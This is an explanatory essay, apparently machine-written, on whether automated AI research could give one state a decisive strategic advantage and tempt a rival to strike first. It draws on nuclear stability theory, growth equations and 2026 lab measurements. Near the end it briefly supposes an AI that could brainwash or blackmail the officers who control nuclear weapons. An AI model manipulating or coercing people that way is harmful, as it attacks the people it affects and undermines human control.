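# Automated AI research and the fear of a rival's sudden decisive advantage

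## The terms of the question: first strikes, stability and automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. They write code, run experiments and, in the fuller versions, decide what to try next. Such a system is not itself a weapon, but some writers on international security now ask whether it could lead a frightened rival state to attack. They worry that a country whose AI research accelerated sharply might soon become so powerful that its rival would suddenly and permanently lose its security, and that the rival, expecting this, would rather fight while it still had a chance.

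The question matters in late 2026 because AI research has started to change. Laboratories report that AI systems do a measurable share of their work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the current use of coding agents (AI programs that write and test software) in AI engineering as the early stages of a self-reinforcing process. Governments also talk about AI as a contest. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans. President Trump has been blunter: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China shares this view yet, and they see no sign so far that Beijing is determined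 to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they came to fear that vulnerable bombers and missiles would tempt either side to strike first. Most of the terms used here come from them, and some fit AI research less well than they fit missiles.

### When a balance is stable

Two books published in 1946 set out opposing views of the atomic bomb's purpose. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, saw the bomb as a threat to cities, useful mainly for preventing war, because no victory would be worth having if the loser could still retaliate. William Borden expected nuclear forces to attack each other. According to Michael Gerson's account in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Borden thought the winner would be the side that destroyed the enemy's ability to retaliate, and that attacks on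 cities could come later. Strategists now use the term counterforce for the ability Borden described, to destroy a rival's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, before the rival uses them. Brodie's deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

A large arsenal does not guarantee that capability. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, by Gerson's figures, but American officials still feared a surprise attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence "is not automatic". He blamed some of the complacency about deterrence on people who treated the arms race as a matter of matching one striking force against another.

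In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called a balance stable only when neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. His example was the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. The man who drew first therefore had the advantage, and each knew that the other knew it. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have much reason to hurry.

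That is the core of crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. Schelling and Morton Halperin opened *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with the same idea, that the worst feature of the strategic weapons of the day was the great advantage they might give to whichever side started a war. Schelling later credited the point to Wohlstetter. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton (2013) proposed a tighter definition, in which a crisis is stable when fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither state a reason, real or perceived, to launch before its enemy does. The word "perceived" is important for AI because a state can act on a false fear as readily as on a true one.

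Weapons that could not survive an attack put their owner under use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because an enemy may destroy it or make it useless if the owner waits. Schelling thought the worst cases were a weapon too exposed to strike second and a weapon so specialised in destroying missiles on the ground that it would lose most of its value once the other side had launched. He wrote that owning such weapons is "a tacit declaration to the enemy that one expects to strike first". By contrast, the owner of a well-hidden, inaccurate weapon that could devastate a country but not hit its forces gains nothing by striking first. Schelling accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons good only for killing civilians make the balance more stable.

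Fear of this kind can lead to pre-emption, which is attacking because one believes the rival's own attack is imminent, or to prevention, which is attacking now because one expects the rival to be much stronger later. Cold War planners worked mainly on pre-emption. Soviet war plans in the 1960s rested entirely on pre-empting an American attack, according to Acton, and early American plans also relied heavily on pre-emption, although no state has ever used a nuclear weapon out of fear of an impending nuclear attack. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) describes a spiral of mutual suspicion in the same setting. Automated research raises mostly the preventive worry, because a rival would fear the position the leader will hold in some months or years. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. For example, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic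 Stability* (2026) uses both "preventive" and "preemptive" for the strike that states in a stable balance feel no pressure to launch.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

The design of a weapon can create the temptation to strike first. In an example with invented numbers, two states each have 100 missiles in 100 silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability 0.8, independently of any other warhead.

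Suppose that two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and that each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 80 silos on average. The attacker then has no missiles left, while the victim has 20. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the strike destroys 96 silos on average. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads, and the victim has four missiles with 40.

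| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Warheads per silo | Average silos destroyed | Victim's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 96 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 60 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker destroys an average of 0.8 enemy missiles for each one it launches. If each carries ten, and the attacker aims two at each silo, the average is 4.8. Both states own the same force, so each can make this calculation and see that the other has made it too. Whichever strikes first ends up far ahead, and a government that waits risks losing 960 warheads to an enemy that has used 200. The ten-warhead force therefore tempts both sides to strike first, even a side that did not want war.

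There is an objection to this, and it is a good one. Forty surviving warheads could still destroy forty cities, and that is twice what the victim had left in the single-warhead case. A leader who cared only about the damage to come would find either attack suicidal. But the attacker need not stop at 20 missiles. If it fires 40, it puts four warheads on every silo and has about an 85 per cent chance of leaving no missile at all, with 600 warheads still in hand. With one warhead per missile the same strike would take 400 missiles, four times what it owns. (Submarines at sea would spoil the calculation, and that is much of the reason for building them.)

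In 1960, Schelling calculated how many missiles a Soviet first strike would need if each missile could hit only one target. He supposed that the United States needed about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying an American one. To leave fewer than 100, the Soviet Union would need just over 200 missiles against an American force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. He inferred that a high equal limit on missiles might be more stable than a low one, because the larger the defender's force, the larger the multiple of it the attacker needs. This no longer holds if missiles carry multiple warheads. With ten warheads each, the attacker could fire 2,400 shots from 240 missiles, less than a third of an 800-missile force. Acton notes that the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy favoured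 removing the extra warheads from American land-based missiles because this would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first.

Calculations like these measure only first-strike stability, a property of the hardware. Acton treats it as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because emotion, bad advice and misperception also affect a decision to attack. In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Wohlstetter himself rejected strategic stability, the umbrella term for such ideas, arguing that it rests on the false belief that countries attack mostly because they mistakenly expect to be attacked. Acton replies that its defenders never held that belief. Political disputes bring two states close to war, and vulnerable weapons may then lead one of them to attack.

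This seems right for pre-emption, and it suggests asking whether automated AI research would give a state one more reason to attack in a crisis that had begun over something else, such as Taiwan. Prevention raises the broader question of whether automated research could cause the crisis, since a state that expects to lose its security for good may start one itself.

### From missiles to research

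The feedback loop is the process in which better AI speeds up AI research, which yields still better AI. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating. How strong the loop is today is an empirical question. Rendall and colleagues point out that the loop could extend beyond software, because AI might also improve the design and manufacture of the chips it runs on, and because success attracts more investment. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production.

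A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. A lead that a rival can copy or steal within months does not qualify. To impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would presumably need a way round that rival's second-strike capability. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence, and others who think countermeasures would defeat such attempts.

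Schelling had already considered a case in which the danger came from research. He found it reassuring that both sides had missile submarines nobody could find, but the US Navy was urgently looking for ways to find them. He thought the search had to continue, because the Soviet Union might discover a method first and because learning about detection helps a navy hide its own submarines. Yet he also thought Americans should perhaps hope the search failed. Automated research would put a government in the same position across many fields at once. A system that might help find submarines might also help hide them, and its owner may not know beforehand which it will do better.

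Automated research does not fit neatly into either of Schelling's categories, strike-first and strike-back weapons. The leading state (the one whose AI research is ahead) destroys nothing by running it, but the trailing state has to fear that its deterrent will become worthless without anyone attacking it. A missile strike on silos would be over within the hour, whereas research would presumably take months or years to have that effect, which gives the trailing state time to think and to choose when to act. It would still feel pressure to use its weapons before they became useless, but that pressure would build more slowly.

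Horowitz argues that the concept of stability can in principle apply well beyond nuclear weapons. His study covers AI for specific tasks, such as early warning of a missile attack, not general-purpose AI. His main claim is that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. He acknowledges that he has little direct evidence for this yet. If it is true, a technology that weakened that confidence would be more worrying than any of the uses he examines.

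The argument that automated research creates pressure to attack is a chain of four links:

1. The loop widens a lead. The state that is ahead pulls further ahead, instead of watching others catch up.
2. The lead becomes decisive. Better AI turns into power that a nuclear-armed rival cannot offset.
3. The rival sees it coming, and early enough to do something about it.
4. The rival prefers to attack. It judges war better than waiting, arming, stealing the technology or striking a bargain.

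All four links have to hold. If, for illustration, each has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think a war from this cause unlikely. But the rival acts on what it believes, so the first two links only have to look true to the rival. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear forces, arguing that even an unjustified worry about a first strike might leave states quick to launch. They also think policymakers are likely, for now, to make the opposite error and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In that case a real danger would go unnoticed and nobody would attack.

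The fourth link requires the most of a government. China and the United States are both nuclear powers, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The Cuban crisis also shows that fear of a first strike can lead to dangerous acts other than an attack. Acton writes that early that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Khrushchev did not attack, but the news was part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

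## How automated research could widen a lead

When a country leads in a technology, others can usually catch up for less than it cost to get ahead, because they can copy the leader's products, hire its engineers and avoid its mistakes. A rival that is behind therefore has little reason to panic. Automated AI research would be different if a country's lead in AI let it do research faster, so that the lead kept growing. Whether that would happen depends on how fast this feedback loop can run and what might slow it down.

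### Software, chip designs and factories

Suppose a laboratory uses a fixed stock of chips to run AI systems as researchers, and they find a way to halve the computing a model needs for the same work. The laboratory can now run twice as many researchers on the same chips, or use the freed computing to train a more capable model and run better researchers. Either way, the next improvement should come sooner, unless it is much harder to find than the last one.

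*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, where the leading companies now employ thousands. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in a day. The paper counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes systems as good as human experts that cost no more to run than today's. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

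Loops that run through hardware are slower. AI can already help to design chips, but a factory has to make the new chips before anyone can run a model on them. Improving the factories takes longest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares how long one cycle takes in different loops. An agent can redesign its own scaffold (the program that feeds a model its tasks and tools) in seconds. A better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, takes decades.

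A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, retold by Ord, shows why people still take the hardware loop seriously. If AI did all the work of making chips faster, and each doubling of chip speed doubled the speed of that AI, then a first doubling of two years would be followed by one of one year, then six months, and so on, until chip speed became infinite after four years. Real factories would stop this well before then. Still, the loops can strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, in which growth becomes infinite within six years.

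Over a year or two, software matters most between two rival states, because a laboratory can start using a better model almost immediately. The supply of chips still limits how many automated researchers each state can run.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this, and most writers on the loop borrow it. Call the level of software A, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. New ideas arrive at a rate that depends on the research effort, E, and on how much researchers have already found:

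rate of change of A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, A also sets the effort, because doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Putting A in place of E and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

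growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant that depends partly on the stock of chips. The sign of λ − β matters most, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) and divides the time the next doubling takes by the same factor. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months. The last column compares the leading state with a trailing state that follows the same curve six months later.

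| λ − β | First four doublings (months) | A after 18 months (start = 1) | Leader's A ÷ follower's A at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 68 | about 12 |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | about 5 | 1.5 |

In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. In the bottom row, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. All three followers are six months behind and start at half the leader's level. After eighteen months, the follower in the top row has fallen to a twelfth of the leader's level, while the follower in the bottom row has risen to about two-thirds.

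Ord shows that A could not become infinite in month 20 if each trip round the loop took at least some minimum time, however large the gains from each trip, because only a finite number of trips fit into 20 months. He thinks it likelier that growth speeds up while the loop gets shorter, then settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally flattens as software nears some ceiling. He thinks this would still be dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year.

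Chan and colleagues estimate λ − β by averaging figures that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data in three areas of AI research. They get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent doubling time for training efficiency, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after roughly 17 months, when a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

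That calculation is sensitive to the values of λ and β. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1 because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and 1.40 is well above that cap. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 removes the acceleration entirely. But the estimates rest mainly on the ratio of λ to β, and lowering both numbers while keeping that ratio means the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues use the ratio for their main test, in which progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

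They also describe errors that could push the estimates either way. Laboratories were buying far more chips during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from chips, in which case the true ratio is lower. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that laboratories make after the main training run, so the true ratio could be higher. Economists have tested such equations on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than the growth in the table.

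### What happens to a six-month lead

Automated research could widen a lead if it sped up the leading state's work but not its rival's. For example, a state might be six months ahead, measured in months of progress at today's pace. If its research then ran ten times faster for two months while the rival's pace stayed the same, the leader would make 20 months of progress and the rival would make 2. The lead would grow to 6 + 20 − 2 = 24 months.

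That assumes the rival never gets the same speed-up. The rival might get it later, when its own software reaches the point where the leader's began to speed up. Or both states might speed up at the same time, perhaps because they bought the same tools.

| Months since the leader's speed-up began | Gap if the rival never speeds up | Gap if the rival speeds up on reaching the same level | Gap if both speed up on the same day |
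|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

In the middle case, the rival reaches the take-off point in month 6, makes its own 20 months of progress in two months, and is six months behind again by month 8. It passes every milestone six months after the leader, but for the four months before its own take-off, the leader is two years ahead at the old pace of progress. If the leader's speed-up lasted instead of stopping after two months, the gap would grow by nine months every month and reach five years by the time the rival's take-off began.

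If the leader and the rival both speed up tenfold, the rival gains something, because it then needs only about 18 days to reach the leader's current level.

A rival "six months behind" may be nearly level with the leader or far less capable, depending on how fast the leader is progressing. Ord similarly warns that a faster loop of AI improving AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival only a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Whether two years of extra AI progress would give a state military dominance is a separate question.

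### What could hold the loop back

Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, which is longer than the two months in the example. A laboratory cannot use a new model until it has trained it. It can keep improving the model it already has, and better methods may shorten the runs, but they say it is unclear how much either would help. A tenfold speed-up for two months would therefore have to come almost entirely from the quicker parts of the work.

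The strongest objection may be that experiments need chips too. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a laboratory with 20 million AI researchers and no extra chips may have far more ideas than it can test. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how a shortage of chips affects the growth equation. If extra researchers can readily substitute for missing chips, explosive growth requires the usual condition, that λ exceeds β. If they cannot, it requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would have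 been enough to set off an explosion, so automation would hardly matter.

The reply is that automated researchers may need fewer chips per discovery. They could learn from small experiments and extrapolate, as laboratories already do to some extent. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but they say nobody knows whether experiments have to. A state with many more chips would at least wait less time to run its experiments.

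Some of the work may also be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model whose training depends on two processes, each using half the computing power, where AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that one's use to zero, the total would fall by half, so efficiency would double once and then stop improving. They call this a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. To the trailing state, a spurt would look just like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several researchers have remarked that AI so far picks only the low-hanging fruit.

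The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that explosive growth rests on implausible assumptions, since ideas get harder to find, the slowest step holds back the rest, and hardware runs into physical limits. He adds that capability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially, for instance, while the ratings of chess programs have climbed roughly in a straight line. Ord, though not responding to Thorstad, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. The chess example therefore settles little, because it depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad's other objections do not have this problem, and Ord himself expects ceilings and a minimum loop time to end the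 process.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that the loop speeds up only a narrow set of abilities. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a test shows within minutes whether a change has worked, but improve no faster than before at tasks without a quick test. The leader would then have a real advantage, but only in some fields.

These limits slow the leader, while theft and imitation help the rival. A trained model is a file, which makes it unusually easy to copy. In *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimate that open models (those anyone can download) were four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. That short lag suggests that leads in AI do not last long, but it comes from a period in which everyone moved at about the same speed. If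 one laboratory ran ten times faster, a rival four months behind it would be missing 40 months of progress at the old pace. Imitators also learn mostly from models that companies release, and a laboratory in the middle of an explosion might release little, since it uses its newest systems internally first.

If the rival in the example stole the leader's model in month 2, it would have the leader's software as of that day, and the 24-month gap would almost disappear. But it would be running the model on its own chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a tenth as many automated researchers, and it would start to fall behind again unless it kept stealing. Theft is therefore most useful to a state that has plenty of hardware but is short of ideas.

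### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures use a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes "leads" as the fifth level, at which AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at "collaborates", the level at which AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

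To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rise since February is steep enough that some of it must be real, but the exact figure deserves less trust because Anthropic assessed itself using its own product.

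The share of tasks AI does also does not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly, which is very different from "collaborating" on 90 per cent. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

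OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a report by Help Net Security that month, added that humans had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report showing that the median researcher there went from spending almost nothing a day on coding agents in February to about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that staff got early access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

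Results vary widely from problem to problem. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents were trying to raise a score, a kind of task they do well. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but mostly fail at complex debugging.

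AI models did less well in a test by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Earlier entrants had already found the easy gains, so the contest is a fair model of research in which ideas have become hard to find.

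### Whether progress has sped up

If the loop were already strong, AI progress should be getting faster. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes this. It estimates that progress would double once researchers work about five times faster, and that a 40-fold speed-up would far more than double it. By that estimate, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace, though the post expresses doubt that the gain is real.

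The disagreement is about how much research time is spent waiting, mainly for chips, and how much is spent on work that a faster researcher could finish sooner. The answer matters a good deal for the rivalry between states. If Anthropic is right, AI can write most of a lab's code and barely widen that lab's lead.

Benchmarks have not settled whether automated research is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic looked for an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the result depends on where the new trend is assumed to start. Progress speeds up 1.86 times if the trend starts at Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it starts at Opus 4.6. The larger figure rests on about two months of data and one very good model. Epoch AI had earlier found a 90 per cent acceleration in the index, but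 dated it to April 2024, when the laboratories were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That was well before agents did much research. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the progress of recent years as rapid but largely steady.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and chips, have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling the effort seems to double efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would have to improve the AI researchers enough to double the effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

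They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on what engineers say AI does for them. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the gains shrink with each round. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but that the figure has been rising. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

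Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold lies ahead, and think newer systems are probably approaching it. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that last months. Their 17-month calculation and the 9 per cent can both be right, because the first is for what would follow full automation and the second is for laboratories where people still do much of the work.

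Outsiders would learn more from the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers than from any of these figures, but no laboratory publishes it. A second method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper calculates the gain in research per index point by multiplying that share by a factor they put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, the share would have to exceed about half for the gain to reach 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still low, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

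## Whether a research lead becomes a decisive advantage

A state far ahead of its rivals in AI research has better software than they do. To control them, it would also have to turn that software into power they could not resist, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

The usual definition of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his wording. By this definition, the leader must be able to get its way against every rival, even on matters they would go to war over, such as their territory or the survival of their governments. A United States that could disarm China but not Russia would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

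Many large advantages are not decisive. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still has limited leverage over Russia, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast. On issues it cares about enough, Russia can always take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. The political scientist James Fearon makes the same point about North Korea in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely.

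A temporary military edge is not enough for a decisive advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. This did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but it could neither push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe nor stop it from building its own bomb.

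*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure or with much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only the monopoly meets Bostrom's standard. Subnuclear dominance would still be very valuable, and Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital.

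### The argument for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote him as writing that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious about whether this would happen, and they oppose trying it. The argument has four premises:

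1. Automated research takes AI from roughly human ability to well beyond it while rivals still have weaker systems.
2. The leader's AI then speeds up weapons science as it sped up AI research, and finds ways to locate, disable or intercept a rival's nuclear forces.
3. The leader builds and deploys the new weapons before the rival can adapt.
4. The retaliation that the leader still has to expect is small enough for it to accept.

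The first premise depends on the growth of the feedback loop and on how large a lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by capability. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level the leader could dominate anyone even one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it may be more plausible that the leader would need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. In that case, a lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader climbed many levels in that time.

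The second premise depends on skill at AI research carrying over to physics and engineering. This is uncertain because AI has so far advanced fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) contrast two predictions about AI's effect on science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories and so keeping those theories in use. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large speed-up is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of it.

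They use submarines to show what such a speed-up might mean. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

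That is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues do not claim that anyone has seen a tenfold speed-up. They describe one way it could begin. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and one that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. Generative AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote in February 2026. After a breakthrough, a navy would still have to deploy the sensors at sea.

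### Submarines, mobile missiles and command networks

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a joint interview with Winter-Levy that there are three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

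Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and almost everything else except low-frequency sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that might pick up the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Winter-Levy takes this possibility seriously but doubts it would be enough. Underwater drones can't operate for long, some sensors would have to sit in waters the rival patrols, and the rival could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

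Mobile missiles are easier to see but can hide in more places. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, which can shelter in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage netting. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, however advanced, because the attacker lacks information and the problem is too complex. Decoys make the attacker's task harder. A defender who worried that its submarines could be found at sea could also move them into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. It could also hide weapons in space or on the seabed.

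Command networks look like the most natural target for AI, because an attack on them could consist entirely of software. Fearon proposes disconnecting them from outside networks much more strictly than today, and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also notes that jamming or disabling a network works only for a while, so the attacker would have to quickly follow up with a physical strike or the overthrow of the government. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, but he thinks that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems.

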